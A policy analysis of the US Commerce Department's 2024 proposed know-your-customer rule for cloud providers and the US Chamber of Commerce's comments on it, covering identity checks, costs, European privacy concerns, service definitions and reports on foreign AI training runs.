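# The US Chamber of Commerce's 2024 comments on the proposed know-your-customer rule for cloud providers

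## What the Commerce Department proposed and how the Chamber answered

On 29 January 2024, the US Department of Commerce (the Department) proposed a rule that would require American cloud companies to verify the identities of their foreign customers and to report any who use their machines to train a large artificial intelligence (AI) model. The rule would apply to cloud companies a version of the know-your-customer (KYC) requirements that banks have long had to follow. The US Chamber of Commerce (the Chamber), a private business association, responded on 29 April 2024, the last day for comments. It asked the government to drop or narrow the identity checks and to cut back the AI reports.

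The rule concerns Infrastructure as a Service (IaaS), meaning rented computing, storage or networking on which customers run software they choose. Instead of buying servers, a company can open an account with a provider such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft and use machines that the provider maintains in its own data centre.

### The problem the Department described

A hacker abroad who rents a server in the United States also gets a US internet protocol (IP) address, the number that identifies a machine on the internet, and can hide among ordinary American traffic. The law makes hiding there easier because it bars the National Security Agency from monitoring American networks, as The Record's *Know-your-customer executive order facing stiff opposition from cloud industry* explained in April 2024.

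The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Department that handles export controls and technology security, explained the problem in its proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). It said foreign attackers had used rented US servers to steal data and intellectual property, to spy and to threaten critical infrastructure. The attackers could then quickly move to replacement servers, it said, which made them hard to follow.

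Resellers make users harder to identify. Many people who use American cloud services buy them from a foreign reseller that holds the account with the US provider. The reseller might keep no record of its customers' identities, so investigators who serve a legal demand on the US provider may learn little more than the reseller's name.

### From executive order to proposed rule

The first attempt to deal with this came on 19 January 2021, the last full day of Donald Trump's first term. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (Trump, 2021), better known as Executive Order 13984 (EO 13984), gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to propose regulations requiring US providers to verify the identity of foreign account holders. The order listed the records providers would have to keep, including national identification numbers. It also called for powers to restrict the accounts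 of certain foreign persons and countries, and allowed the Secretary to exempt providers that follow good security practices.

Robert O'Brien, the national security adviser, presented the order as closing a "security loophole". O'Brien (2021) asserted that abuse of US cloud infrastructure had played a role in every cyber incident of the previous four years, including the intrusions at the US firms FireEye and SolarWinds. He gave no evidence in his statement for this very broad claim.

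Joe Biden took office the next day, and the new administration paused pending regulatory actions for review. In *A Final Trump EO Would Regulate Cloud, Software and Remote Computing Services*, lawyers at the firm Wiley told clients that it was unclear whether the order would survive. They warned that it could reach far beyond foreign adversaries and change the way many internet services operate.

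The order survived, but the 180 days ran out in July 2021 without a proposal. On 24 September, the U.S. Department of Commerce instead requested comments in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021). Its fifteen numbered questions covered, among other things, what providers already knew about their customers, how European privacy law might interfere, and whether checking foreigners would in practice mean checking everybody. In one question, the department acknowledged that attackers can often supply fake names and government documents, and asked whether the rule should therefore put more weight on monitoring accounts over time than on checks at the start.

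The Department counted 21 comments. Many commenters supported record-keeping duties, while some thought any such rule would fail because capable attackers know how to avoid identity checks. Most expected substantial costs. Commenters also reported that practices varied among providers, although providers normally asked for an email address and a payment method.

More than two years then passed before the Department proposed a rule. In the meantime, the White House included the idea in the National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023, and officials fought hard to keep it there against pressure from the industry, according to The Record's *Tech industry leaders and White House clash over plan*.

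On 30 October 2023 Biden signed Executive Order 14110 (EO 14110) on AI (Federal Register, 2023). Section 4.2 added two requirements to the unfinished cloud rule. The Department had 90 days to propose that providers report foreign persons who use their services to train large AI models that could help in cyberattacks, and 180 days to propose that foreign resellers also verify their customers.

The first of these deadlines probably explains the timing of the rule. It fell ninety days after 30 October, on Sunday 28 January 2024, and the Department published its proposal the next day, covering both executive orders in one document. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024), Alan Estevez, the under secretary in charge of the bureau, said the rule put foreign attackers "on notice". The public had until 29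 April to comment.

### How the identity checks would work

The proposal centres on the customer identification program, a provider's written procedures for collecting customers' details, verifying foreign customers and keeping records. Every US provider of IaaS would need one, as would US companies that resell another provider's service, though resellers could adopt that provider's program by agreement. The rule would not cover foreign subsidiaries of US providers. The Department set minimum requirements and let each provider choose its methods based on its size, products and risks.

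A provider would first determine whether a new customer is a US person. The term covers citizens, lawful permanent residents, entities organized under US law (including their foreign branches) and anyone located in the United States. A French student in Boston would count as a US person. The provider would then do the same for the customer's beneficial owners, meaning individuals who own or control at least 25 percent of the customer or exercise substantial control over it. If the customer and all its beneficial owners are US persons, the rest of the rule would not apply to the account. An American company in which an investor living in Germany holds a 30 percent stake would still have to go through the checks.

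Providers would have to conduct "reasonable due diligence" on anyone who claims to be a US person, so Americans would have to answer questions too. The Department acknowledged in its explanation of the rule that providers would collect basic details from all prospective customers and verify only the foreign ones.

The details that a provider would have to obtain from a foreign customer or foreign beneficial owner are:

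- name and address, including the location from which the customer will use the service;
- means and source of payment, such as a card number or a cryptocurrency wallet;
- email address and telephone number;
- the IP addresses from which anyone uses or administers the account, with the date and time of each access.

A company would also have to name its beneficial owners and the jurisdiction under whose laws it exists. The Department dropped national identification numbers, which EO 13984 had listed, because public feedback had persuaded it that checking them would be unduly burdensome and unnecessary for verifying identity.

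Providers would have to verify a customer's identity before opening an account. They could use documents, other methods or both, as long as the procedure let them form a "reasonable belief" about who the customer is. Each provider's program would also have to specify when to refuse or close an account if verification failed, and on what terms (such as restricted permissions or closer monitoring) a customer could use an account while the provider kept trying. This last provision is hard to reconcile with the requirement to verify first, and the Department asked commenters whether providers should be able to grant access before verification succeeds.

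Providers would keep the records for at least two years after the account closes or the customer last uses it, and would limit access to employees who need the records. Providers would recheck customers' information periodically, and customers would have to tell them about new beneficial owners.

Each provider would also have to send the Department a certification form describing its verification tools and listing its number of customers, its foreign resellers and the number of foreign accounts it had been unable to verify. The provider would renew the certification every year, attesting that it had reviewed the program and updated it for new products and threats. The Department could demand a copy of any program within ten calendar days, carry out compliance assessments and request an audit.

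Foreign resellers would have to meet the same standard, but the US provider would be responsible for their compliance. It would collect each reseller's paperwork and file it annually. If there was evidence that a reseller had no working program or was making no good-faith effort to prevent abuse, the provider would have to take steps to close the reseller's account. If the provider knew that the reseller had not fixed the problem, it would have to end the relationship within 30 calendar days. In effect, the Department would use American providers to police companies it cannot easily regulate itself.

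The Department expected to require compliance within one year of publishing a final rule. A provider could get an exemption from the customer identification program by running an approved set of security practices, which the Department called an Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program (the abuse deterrence program). The exemption would not cover the AI training reports.

### Special measures and penalties

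Under the proposed identity checks, providers would mostly decide which customers to accept, but the proposal's "special measures" would let the Secretary of Commerce prohibit accounts or attach conditions to them. The Secretary could act against a foreign person with a pattern of using US IaaS for malicious cyber activity, or of selling it to those who do. The Secretary could also act against a foreign jurisdiction with "any significant number" of such people, which could affect customers there who have done nothing wrong.

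The proposal would place some limits on the Secretary, who would have to consult the Departments of State, Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary would also have to consider the competitive disadvantage to US providers and the harm to legitimate business. A measure would lapse after 365 days unless the Secretary published an extension.

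It is less clear when providers would have to act on a measure. In its explanation, the Department describes a determination that takes effect 30 days after publication. Under the proposed regulation itself, the Secretary would impose the measure immediately, but providers would have at least 180 days from the determination before they had to act on it. EO 13984 also contains a 180-day delay, but it runs from the final regulations. Regulatory text normally prevails over the accompanying explanation, so providers would probably have about six months.

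EO 13984 specifies no penalties, so the Department took them from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which is also the legal basis for US sanctions. Failing to maintain a customer identification program, failing to file a report or certification, and making false statements to the Department would all be violations. The maximum civil penalty per violation is $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Willful violations could bring a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

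### The Chamber's letter

The Chamber addressed its comments to Estevez. Two officials of its Cyber, Space, and National Security Division signed them: Vincent Voci, vice president for cyber policy and operations, and Christopher Roberti, senior vice president. Voci (2024) describes the Chamber's members as including global cloud companies, technology and cybersecurity firms, financial businesses, and companies in every sector that rely on cloud services. The Chamber was therefore writing for both the businesses that would have to run the checks and those that buy cloud services.

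The letter is conciliatory about aims. Voci and Roberti acknowledge that the program is meant to help law enforcement obtain information, to make it harder for foreign entities to misuse US infrastructure and to protect national security, and they call these objectives important. Nor do they dispute the Department's description of the threat. Their own is much the same: sophisticated attackers set up new infrastructure rapidly, and often obscure their location and identity to stay ahead of investigators. The quarrel is over the remedy, and the letter makes six main recommendations about it:

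1. The government should revise or rescind EO 13984 and promote good cybersecurity practice instead.
2. The Department should go ahead with the abuse deterrence program, which the Chamber supports, but spell out more clearly which practices it expects.
3. The Department should eliminate the customer identification program or narrow it significantly.
4. The Department should take account of what the program would cost, especially for small businesses.
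5. The Department should change the exemptions from the program and the process for obtaining them.
6. The Department should modify the AI training reports to cure what the Chamber regards as legal, technical and policy defects.

Under the first heading of its letter, the Chamber also asks the Department to split the rule into separate rulemakings for EO 13984 and EO 14110, because it considers each order large and complex enough to need its own consultation.

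The Chamber had said much of this before. It says in the letter that it has warned since January 2021 that KYC requirements would hurt US providers in Europe, and the record supports this. Its 25 October 2021 response to the Department's first request for comments, signed by the same two men, refers to a letter it sent to the acting head of the White House budget office on 27 January 2021, eight days after Trump signed the order (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2021). The Chamber said in January that it supported the order's goal, but by October it was asking for the order's repeal.

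The 2021 letter argued that EO 13984 overlapped with a newer Biden order on cybersecurity, would do little to reduce cyber risk, and did not fit providers' existing defences. It also argued that the order would weaken US companies in the European Union and disrupt negotiations over transatlantic data flows. The 2024 comments repeat the passage on European competition almost word for word, but omit the letter's objection to collecting national identification numbers, a requirement the Department had since removed.

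The larger change is that the Chamber now had fallback positions. In 2021 it asked for rescission and proposed no narrower version of the identity checks. The 2024 letter still asks first for the order to be revised or rescinded. If the order stands, it asks the Department to drop the customer identification program. If the program stays, it asks the Department to apply it in tiers, according to a provider's size, complexity, products and risk, and to limit the checks to customers from "countries of concern" or, at a minimum, exempt customers from allied countries and trade partners. These requests are spread across recommendations 1, 3, 4 and 5, and the letter does not present them as a sequence.

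Estevez could not grant all of the Chamber's requests, because only a president can revise or rescind an executive order. Dropping the checks while EO 13984 remained in force would also have been difficult, since Trump had directed the Secretary to propose regulations that "require" providers to verify foreign customers. The Department did have room to grant the Chamber's more modest requests to narrow the checks, because the same order directs the Secretary to avoid an undue burden on providers and permits exemptions for any provider or type of account.

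## Whether identity checks would deter attackers, and at what cost

The Chamber mainly objects that identity checks would cost providers a great deal and stop few attackers. It argues that the checks depend on attackers telling the truth, that the most dangerous attackers can fake or steal an identity, and that attackers move too quickly for the checks to catch them. It adds that banks, which have long run such checks, work under international standards that cloud computing lacks.

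### Getting past the checks

In the Chamber's letter, Voci and Roberti write that the customer identification program "depends on malicious cyber actors providing truthful information". This overstates the problem, because a provider would have to verify a foreign customer's details through documents or other methods. A false name alone should not be enough to pass the check.

The objection is stronger when an attacker claims to be American. The provider would only have to do "reasonable due diligence" on that claim, and once satisfied it would have no further duties for the account. Steve Kelly of the Institute for Security and Technology, in *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Regulation* (2024), warned that attackers might sign up through American front men, or invent an American persona and support it with a US IP address. The Department seems to have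 seen this gap, since it asked commenters whether the details it wanted would let providers distinguish foreign customers from American ones.

Stolen accounts are even harder to deal with. Voci and Roberti expect hackers linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia to pose as Americans by stealing real customers' credentials. Someone who hijacks an existing American account would never face the check, because providers would run it when a customer opens an account and the rule would not cover accounts that belong entirely to US persons. *Trust & Safety in Cloud Services*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a criminal market in stolen cloud credentials, many of them for dormant accounts.

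This is the most convincing part of the Chamber's argument, but it applies mainly to the most capable attackers. Kelly, too, called the checks a "mere inconvenience" specifically for sophisticated state actors. Ordinary criminals also rent American servers, and having to buy a stolen identity would cost them money and expose them to some risk. Neither the Chamber nor the Department offers evidence on how many of them this would deter.

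Voci and Roberti cite figures from the security firm CrowdStrike showing that in 2023 intruders took 62 minutes on average, and two minutes in the fastest case, to move from the first machine they had broken into to others. These figures have little to do with the rule, because they measure how fast an intruder spreads inside a victim's network, whereas a provider would check a customer's identity before the customer had a server. How quickly attackers abandon one rented server for another matters more, and the Chamber and the Department agree that they do it quickly. But the Department draws the opposite conclusion from the Chamber's. It wants providers to hold records that outlast the account because attackers disappear before anyone can investigate.

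Governments have agreed on common standards for how banks identify customers, but foreign cloud providers generally do not verify identity, according to the Chamber. An attacker turned away by an American provider could therefore rent a server abroad, but would usually lose the American IP address that makes hostile traffic look domestic. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology think tank, adds in *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* that banks can see the content of the transactions they report, while cloud providers generally cannot see their customers' content.

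The rule was also meant to help law enforcement, so identity checks could be useful even if they deterred few attackers. The first purpose in the proposed regulation is to have providers keep records that would "facilitate law enforcement requests", and the second is to prevent attacks. A customer who gives a false name may still leave behind a card number, a cryptocurrency wallet or a log of IP addresses that links one account to others. The Chamber acknowledges the law enforcement purpose but says little about it, beyond observing that false identities make it hard for law enforcement to identify attackers.

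ITIF addresses more directly whether the records would help. It doubts they would, and quotes government representatives as saying that relevant information is "situation-specific and circumstantial". The Department gave no estimate of how many investigations the records would assist.

### What the president's advisers found

The Chamber urges the Department to consider a report by the President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC), a group of industry executives who advise the White House. Several passages in the Chamber's letter follow the report's wording closely, so the two are not independent opinions.

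In *Addressing the Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure by Foreign Malicious Actors* (2023), NSTAC concluded that the identity checks in EO 13984 "would be unlikely to decrease" abuse by foreign attackers and might cause friction with allies. It found no quick and accurate way to tell foreign from domestic users at scale. It also warned that requirements aimed at foreigners would give attackers even more reason to look American.

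This finding clearly supports the Chamber, but less strongly than it first appears. NSTAC was judging a requirement to collect national identification information, and the Department left identification numbers out of the proposal it published four months later. The finding was also an informed judgment rather than a measurement, because nobody had briefed the committee on rigorous studies of the trade-offs, which the committee said made it difficult to estimate the value of possible solutions.

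Some of the people making that judgment had a stake in the answer. Stephen Schmidt of Amazon, which would have to run the checks, and Hock Tan of the technology company Broadcom co-chaired the subcommittee on the subject, according to the summary of NSTAC's May meeting (NSTAC, 2023). The White House had also asked for ideas that would keep a voluntary model led by the private sector.

NSTAC said that existing best practices against abuse should inform how the Department might implement the order. Its findings did not go as far as the Chamber's first request, which was to revise or rescind the order.

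Outside experts were divided. Feldgoise and Dohmen (2024), researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), called the checks "an important step" despite their limitations. They accepted much of what the Chamber said about foreign competitors, writing that American checks alone cannot keep malicious actors off cloud services worldwide because the Commerce Department has no jurisdiction over non-US providers. The Chamber treated the lack of international rules as a reason to drop the checks, while Feldgoise and Dohmen wanted the Department to go ahead and work with allies on matching requirements.

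ITIF wants the identity checks dropped. If the government insists on them, ITIF asks for a review, using criteria set in advance, of whether they deter attackers or only lead them to change their methods. This would be a sensible condition for any final rule, since neither side has much evidence.

### The abuse deterrence program

The Chamber would rather have providers monitor customers' behaviour than verify their identities. To qualify for the proposal's exemption from the identity checks, a provider would need an abuse deterrence program that identifies "Red Flags", or signs of possible malicious activity. These could include suspicious identity documents, unusual account behaviour or a warning from a victim or the police. The provider would have to look for these signs and respond appropriately, for example by monitoring the account, contacting the customer, closing the account or notifying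 law enforcement. It could also conclude that no response was needed.

The provider's board or a senior manager would have to approve and oversee the program. The provider would also train staff, supervise its resellers and update the program as threats change.

Such a program could catch abuse that identity checks would miss, because a hijacked American account may show unusual activity even though its owner is genuine. But it would not by itself give investigators a verified name. The Department partly makes up for this by counting a provider's voluntary cooperation with law enforcement in favour of an exemption. The Department would also consider how robust the program is, how well the provider oversees resellers, and whether the provider takes part in a consortium that shares threat data while protecting privacy.

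The Secretary would decide on each application after consulting the Secretaries of Defense and Homeland Security, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence. The proposal sets no deadline for the decision. An exemption could end "at any time", and the proposal includes no appeal. A provider that lost its exemption could suddenly be in violation because it had no identity program.

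The US-China Business Council, which represents more than 270 American companies, argues in *USCBC Comment on Bureau of Industry and Security* that this gives providers little incentive to seek the exemption. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), whose members are mostly small and medium-sized hosting and network companies, says the deterrence program could be more burdensome than the checks themselves, and that providers would have to collect identity documents to look for suspicious ones.

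The Chamber supports the program but wants to make the exemption more dependable. It asks the Department to:

- develop best practices with industry and exempt any provider whose program follows them;
- set a clear timetable for decisions;
- explain denials in writing and create an appeals process;
- require no identity program while an application or appeal is pending;
- allow at least two years to set up an identity program after a decision;
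- give written, evidence-based reasons before revoking an exemption, and a chance to fix the problem.

Most of these requests are reasonable, since few companies will pay for a security program that earns them an exemption they might lose without warning. The Institute for Security and Technology made similar requests and would also make the deterrence program the normal route for providers instead of the exception.

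The Chamber's timetable, however, allows more delay than necessary. A provider with a weak application could put off the checks throughout the review and the appeal, and then for two more years. The Chamber asks for those two years even after an approval, although an exempt provider would need no identity program. The Institute would pause the deadline only for good-faith efforts, and if these failed, the provider would have the usual one year to comply.

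### What the checks would cost

The U.S. Department of Commerce estimated that the whole rule, including the AI reports, would affect between 25 and 1,837 companies and cost them between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The highest cost estimate is more than 600 times the lowest, which shows how little the Department knew about the market.

The table gives the estimate by task. It spreads one-off costs over ten years at a discount rate of 7 percent. (The Department's lowest total uses a rate of 3 percent, which is why it is slightly below the total shown here.)

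| Task | Low estimate per year | High estimate per year |
|---|---|---|
| Learning about the rule | $3,004 | $397,308 |
| Developing an identity program | $25,122 | $2,307,484 |
| Checking new accounts | $77,880 | $71,532,780 |
| Updating the program | $97,440 | $72,789,288 |
| Annual certifications | $34,580 | $6,644,429 |
| Educating foreign resellers | $13,082 | $2,883,744 |
| Processing reports on resellers and AI training | $25,525 | $15,155,250 |
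| Total | $276,633 | $171,710,283 |

To estimate the cost of checking new accounts, the Department assumed that a manager would need 0.33 hours, or about 20 minutes, to collect and verify one customer's details. At $118 an hour, the average wage doubled to cover benefits and overhead, each check would cost about $39. A company with 1,000 new accounts a year would spend $38,940, and 1,837 such companies would spend $71.5 million. For the low estimate, the Department assumed 20 companies with 100 new accounts each.

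The number of companies is the weakest part of the high estimate. The Department took 25 core providers and added all 1,812 telecommunications resellers in the 2020 census data, which inflates the total because, as it acknowledged, most of those resellers probably do not resell cloud services. But the Department may also have picked the wrong industry. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition says the rule's definition fits the census category for computing infrastructure and web hosting much better, which has more than 17,000 entities.

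Other assumptions make the estimate too low. The line above counts only new accounts, although the Department also wanted providers to collect details from existing customers and recheck them periodically. A limit of 1,000 new foreign accounts a year is hard to believe for the four large companies that the Department itself says dominate the market. The tables include managers' and lawyers' time but omit engineers, software, and any sales that American providers would lose to foreign competitors.

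The coalition cites a 2022 survey by Fenergo, a company that sells compliance software to banks, in which a single customer review cost a bank between $500 and $4,500. Those reviews took between 31 and 210 days, so they were probably far more thorough than anything a cloud provider would do for a customer renting one server. A more relevant figure comes from one of the coalition's members, which estimated that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to set up an identity program. The Department had allowed $9,440, for 80 hours of a manager's time.

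The Chamber gives no dollar figure for the cost of the checks, although the Department had asked for comments on its assumptions. Voci and Roberti call the checks "cost prohibitive" for small businesses and new entrants, and say providers would have to set up new compliance teams. Their main evidence is that banks employ teams to verify identity. That comparison is hard to reconcile with their advice, earlier in the letter, that the government should not compare identity requirements in banking with those for cloud providers.

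The Commerce Department said it lacked the data to put a monetary value on the rule's benefits, and argued instead that the potential costs of attacks are "undoubtedly high". That may well be true, but without an estimate of how many attacks the rule would prevent, high attack costs do not show that its benefits exceed its costs.

### Small providers

The Chamber argues that the checks would burden small companies most. It says many already struggle to afford tools to prevent fraud and account theft, and some hesitate to look for abuse on their own systems because of the legal risks of finding and sharing it. An identity program would take money from those defences. The Chamber therefore wants tiered requirements if the Department keeps the program, and suggests sorting companies by the Census Bureau's industry codes.

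The Department's proposed rule would already let providers fit their programs to their size, products and risks, but every program would have to meet the same minimum requirements. Tiered requirements would therefore help small providers only if they lowered that minimum. The Chamber does not say what each tier should require.

The Department considered excluding small companies entirely but decided against it, saying that even small providers, if left unregulated, could give attackers a way to reach the entire network. This is a strong argument against a blanket exclusion, because attackers would know which providers to use, and the Chamber's account suggests that those providers would have weaker defences. A size limit of 500 employees would also exempt about 99 percent of the resellers that the Department counted. But the Department's reasoning does not rule out a tiered rule that gives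 small companies lighter duties.

### Privacy and business in Europe

The Chamber also claims that the checks would make American providers lose customers abroad, especially in the European Union. Its argument starts with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts how companies collect and transfer personal data. Such data can include names, email addresses and IP addresses. In the Schrems II case, the EU's highest court struck down an arrangement for sending personal data to the United States, and European regulators have since scrutinized American cloud companies because US agencies might get access to the data.

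A new arrangement has been in place since July 2023, and the Chamber fears that anything resembling new American surveillance would undermine European confidence in it. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) similarly warned that the rule would probably undermine American efforts on privacy and international data transfers.

The Chamber also worries that the identity checks would help those in Europe who want to bring back data localization requirements, which force companies to store and process data within a country or region. It points out that earlier drafts of an EU certification scheme for cloud security included such requirements for non-EU companies. It says Chinese providers are already selling below cost to win customers in emerging markets.

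These fears are plausible, but the evidence for them is mostly about European attitudes to American data access in general, and several of the policies the Chamber cites were under way before the Department proposed the rule. The Chamber does not name a customer who has threatened to leave or a European regulator who has objected to the rule, and it does not estimate lost sales. ITIF predicts that the EU would "inevitably" act against the checks, but concedes that foreign governments had so far paid little attention to how the checks affect privacy.

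The design of the checks also weakens the comparison with surveillance, because providers would hold the identity records themselves and their annual forms to the Department would not name verified customers. But the AI training reports would send a foreign customer's name, address and payment details directly to the government.

The Department's answer on privacy lacks detail. It said it had tried to make the rule consistent with national and international obligations, either because the law does not protect the information or because an exemption covers its collection. It did not specify which information or which exemption, and a provider facing a European regulator would need to know both.

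## Which services, countries and AI training runs the rule should cover

The Chamber also asked the Department to apply the rule to fewer services, countries and AI training runs. Some of these changes would correct faults in the draft, but others would open gaps that an attacker or an AI developer could exploit.

### What counts as Infrastructure as a Service

The U.S. Department of Commerce took its definition of an IaaS product from EO 13984. The product must provide "processing, storage, networks, or other fundamental computing resources", and the customer must be able to run "software that is not predefined", such as an operating system or an application. The definition includes free trials and services in which the provider handles some of the maintenance.

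A rented server clearly meets both conditions. In its explanation of the rule, however, the Department also took a position on several services that are harder to classify:

| Service | What it does | Department's position |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual server | Gives a customer part of a physical machine | Covered |
| Dedicated server | Gives a customer a whole physical machine | Covered |
| Content delivery network | Keeps copies of a website's content close to its visitors so that it loads faster | Covered |
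| Proxy service | Passes a customer's internet traffic through another machine | Covered |
| Domain name resolution | Translates a web address into an IP address | Covered |
| Domain name registration | Reserves a web address for a customer | Not covered |

The Department justified the middle three by saying that the definition includes every service in which customers use hardware that somebody else manages. That reading leaves out the second condition. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition objects that customers of a content delivery network choose what the network stores but do not run software on it. The Department might also regard virtual private networks, which encrypt a user's traffic, as proxies. The Coalition objects that their customers do not run software on them either and only pick settings such as the server's location.

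The coalition is largely right about the text, although some content delivery networks also let customers run their own programs, and those would qualify. The Department still has a good reason to cover proxies, since they hide where traffic comes from. If it wants to include them, it should name them in the regulation rather than rely on a definition they do not fit.

The coalition also fears that a provider worried about penalties would read the definition to include blogging platforms and online photo storage. It suggests that software should count as "not predefined" only if the customer has complete control over its contents and capabilities. Choosing from a provider's templates would not be enough. This test would settle most of the hard cases, but it would also exclude proxies from the rule.

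### Blockchains and software services

The Chamber does not discuss any of these cases. Its only request about the definition is that the Department confirm that the rule does not cover public blockchains or sequencers. A public blockchain is a shared ledger that many computers keep in agreement without a central operator, on a network that anyone can join. A sequencer puts transactions in order for a network built on top of another blockchain.

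The Chamber's best argument for exempting public blockchains is that nobody is in charge of one, so nobody could collect customers' details or file a certification. The argument is weaker for sequencers, because a single company can run one.

The other arguments are weaker. Voci and Roberti write that attacking a blockchain would be prohibitively expensive because it would require controlling many of the computers that validate its transactions. But the rule is about people who use rented infrastructure to attack somebody else, which doesn't require taking it over. The Chamber adds that, to its knowledge, nobody has used a blockchain network to attack Americans, but it cites no study.

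The Digital Chamber, a separate trade association for the blockchain industry, argues that most blockchain products already fall outside the definition because customers cannot run their own software on them. It acknowledges that some blockchains are an exception because they run smart contracts, which are programs that users write and store on the network. It says that fees, slow transactions and limited memory make these networks unsuitable for complex or continuous software, so they pose less risk than ordinary cloud computing. That is a reason to exempt them, but it also suggests that the definition as written might include them, so the two associations were right to ask for clarification.

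The Department could exempt the networks without exempting the servers they run on. A foreign company that rents an American server to help run a blockchain would still be an ordinary cloud customer, and the Department could say so in the exemption.

BSA (2024), a software trade association whose members include Microsoft, Oracle and Salesforce, asks for a much larger exclusion. It wants the Department to state that the rule does not cover Software as a Service (finished applications that customers use over the internet) or Platform as a Service (tools for building and running applications on the provider's systems). BSA believes the definition already excludes both because the customer uses software that the provider has defined in advance.

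This is convincing for finished applications, since a company that keeps its sales records in an online program is not running its own software. It is less convincing for platforms, because their customers often write the application themselves and the definition specifically mentions applications. BSA also counts "serverless" products as excluded, although in many of these the customer uploads code and the provider runs it. An attacker could use them to run code too, so excluding all platforms would narrow the rule as well as clarify it.

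### Limiting the checks by country

The Department proposed to check foreign customers from every country. The Chamber does not list the "countries of concern" to which it would limit the checks. It does give examples of the allies and trade partners that it would exempt as a fallback:

- members of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States);
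- NATO members;
- members of the Quad, which links the United States with Australia, India and Japan;
- countries that have free trade agreements with the United States.

The Chamber suggests that the government also consider whether a country has a legal assistance agreement with the United States or has signed the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime.

These exemptions would spare providers a lot of work and meet much of the Chamber's concern about competition in Europe. They might also hinder investigators less than it first appears, since investigators could ask an allied government for help, but this would work only if someone in that country had recorded who the customer was.

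More seriously, the request conflicts with the Chamber's own argument against identity checks. Voci and Roberti say the checks would fail because attackers lie about their identity, nationality and location. Exempting customers by country depends on those same facts. A Russian hacker who would have to pose as American to avoid the checks under the proposed rule could also pose as Canadian, Polish or Indian under the Chamber's version. To prevent this, providers would have to check whether customers really came from the exempt countries, which would cancel much of the saving from the exemption.

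CSET made a similar point in its comments on an October 2023 rule about exports of advanced chips, warning that limits on Chinese cloud access to those chips would rely heavily on providers' identity checks because Chinese entities might hide their location or identity. A country filter therefore works best when added to identity checks, whereas the Chamber presents it as a way to avoid most of them.

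BSA offers a narrower version that avoids some of this difficulty. It says the rule would also apply to foreign governments that buy American cloud services, and suggests exempting those that pose little risk. A provider can confirm that its customer is the Danish tax authority much more easily than it can confirm that an individual lives in Denmark.

### The AI training report

The AI part of the rule has a different purpose, which is to help the government find out who is training large models. Training one takes so much computing that many developers rent it, so cloud providers may be able to identify them. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) recommended that the United States use its lead in cloud computing this way to detect emerging risks earlier.

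Under the proposal, a provider would file a report when it had "knowledge" of a transaction by or for a foreign person that "results or could result" in the training of a covered model. Knowledge would include awareness that such a transaction was highly probable, and the Department could infer it if a provider deliberately avoided learning the facts.

The Department gave four examples of transactions that would require a report:

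- A foreign company signs an agreement to train a covered model on a US provider's machines.
- A US provider invests in a foreign company, partly by giving it computing credits, and has reason to believe the company will use them to train such a model.
- A US company starts training a smaller model for a foreign client and realizes during the work that the model will meet the conditions after all.
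- A US company trains a covered model for a foreign client on equipment housed in another company's building. The company doing the training must report, not the owner of the building.

The provider would have to report within 15 calendar days of the transaction or of learning about it. A foreign reseller would have the same 15 days to report to its US provider, which would have to pass the report on within 30 days of the transaction. If the Department asked for more information, the provider would have 15 days to answer.

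Each report would give much the same details about the customer as the identity checks. It would also describe the training run, including:

- the estimated number of computing operations;
- the expected start and completion dates;
- training practices, including the type of AI chip;
- policies for protecting the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output;
- any security incident in the previous four years in which somebody gained unauthorized access to model weights or source code.

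In its explanation of the rule, the Department describes a shorter report that covers only the customer's details and the existence of the training run, and asks commenters what else it should require. The longer list is in the proposed regulation, which would be binding. The Department estimated that a report would take 20 minutes on average, which may be realistic for the shorter report but is hard to believe for the longer one.

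### Which models would count

The rule would apply to large AI models with abilities that might help someone carry out "malicious cyber-enabled activity", including finding software vulnerabilities, tricking people into revealing information and spreading disinformation. Feldgoise and Dohmen note that most recent language models can write code, which they consider enough to make a model potentially capable of such activity.

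The actual limit would come from technical conditions the Department planned to publish later. It said these might include the amount of computing used to pre-train the model, but proposed no number. ChinaTalk's *Can BIS Control the Cloud* called the definition "somewhat circular".

The Department planned to publish the conditions as interpretive rules, which agencies can issue without asking for comments. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition argues that this would break the Administrative Procedure Act, the law on how federal agencies make rules, because the conditions would create new duties rather than explain existing ones. This objection is strong because nobody could work out a particular number of operations from the words "large AI model", and the number would decide who had to report.

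The Department also defined "training" broadly, as any process in which a model learns from data using computing power. That includes fine-tuning, in which a developer adapts an existing model with additional data, often using far less computing power than the original training. A foreign start-up that adapted a large, freely available model to answer customers' questions could therefore trigger a report. SIIA warned that the rule's potential scope would be "enormous" if it covered fine-tuning, and the Chamber asked the Department to exclude fine-tuning.

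Excluding small jobs like this one makes sense, but the exclusion would need a size limit. Developers can also use a great deal of computing after the first stage of training, for example by rewarding a model for succeeding at practice tasks. If "fine-tuning" included all such work, a developer could add dangerous abilities to a model without anyone having to report it.

### The Chamber's objections to the report

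The Chamber first argues that the reports would conflict with the Stored Communications Act, a federal privacy law. vLex's *18 U.S.C. § 2702 Voluntary Disclosure of Customer Communications Or Records* reproduces the relevant provision, which bars a company that offers remote computing to the public from knowingly giving a customer's records "to any governmental entity" unless an exception applies.

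BSA describes the conflict in more detail than the Chamber does. The customer details in the AI report closely match the basic subscriber information that the government normally needs a subpoena to obtain. Details of the training run would require a court order, or a warrant if they revealed the content of communications. BSA says the proposal does not account for these requirements. The Department had said only that the rule did not conflict with any federal rules.

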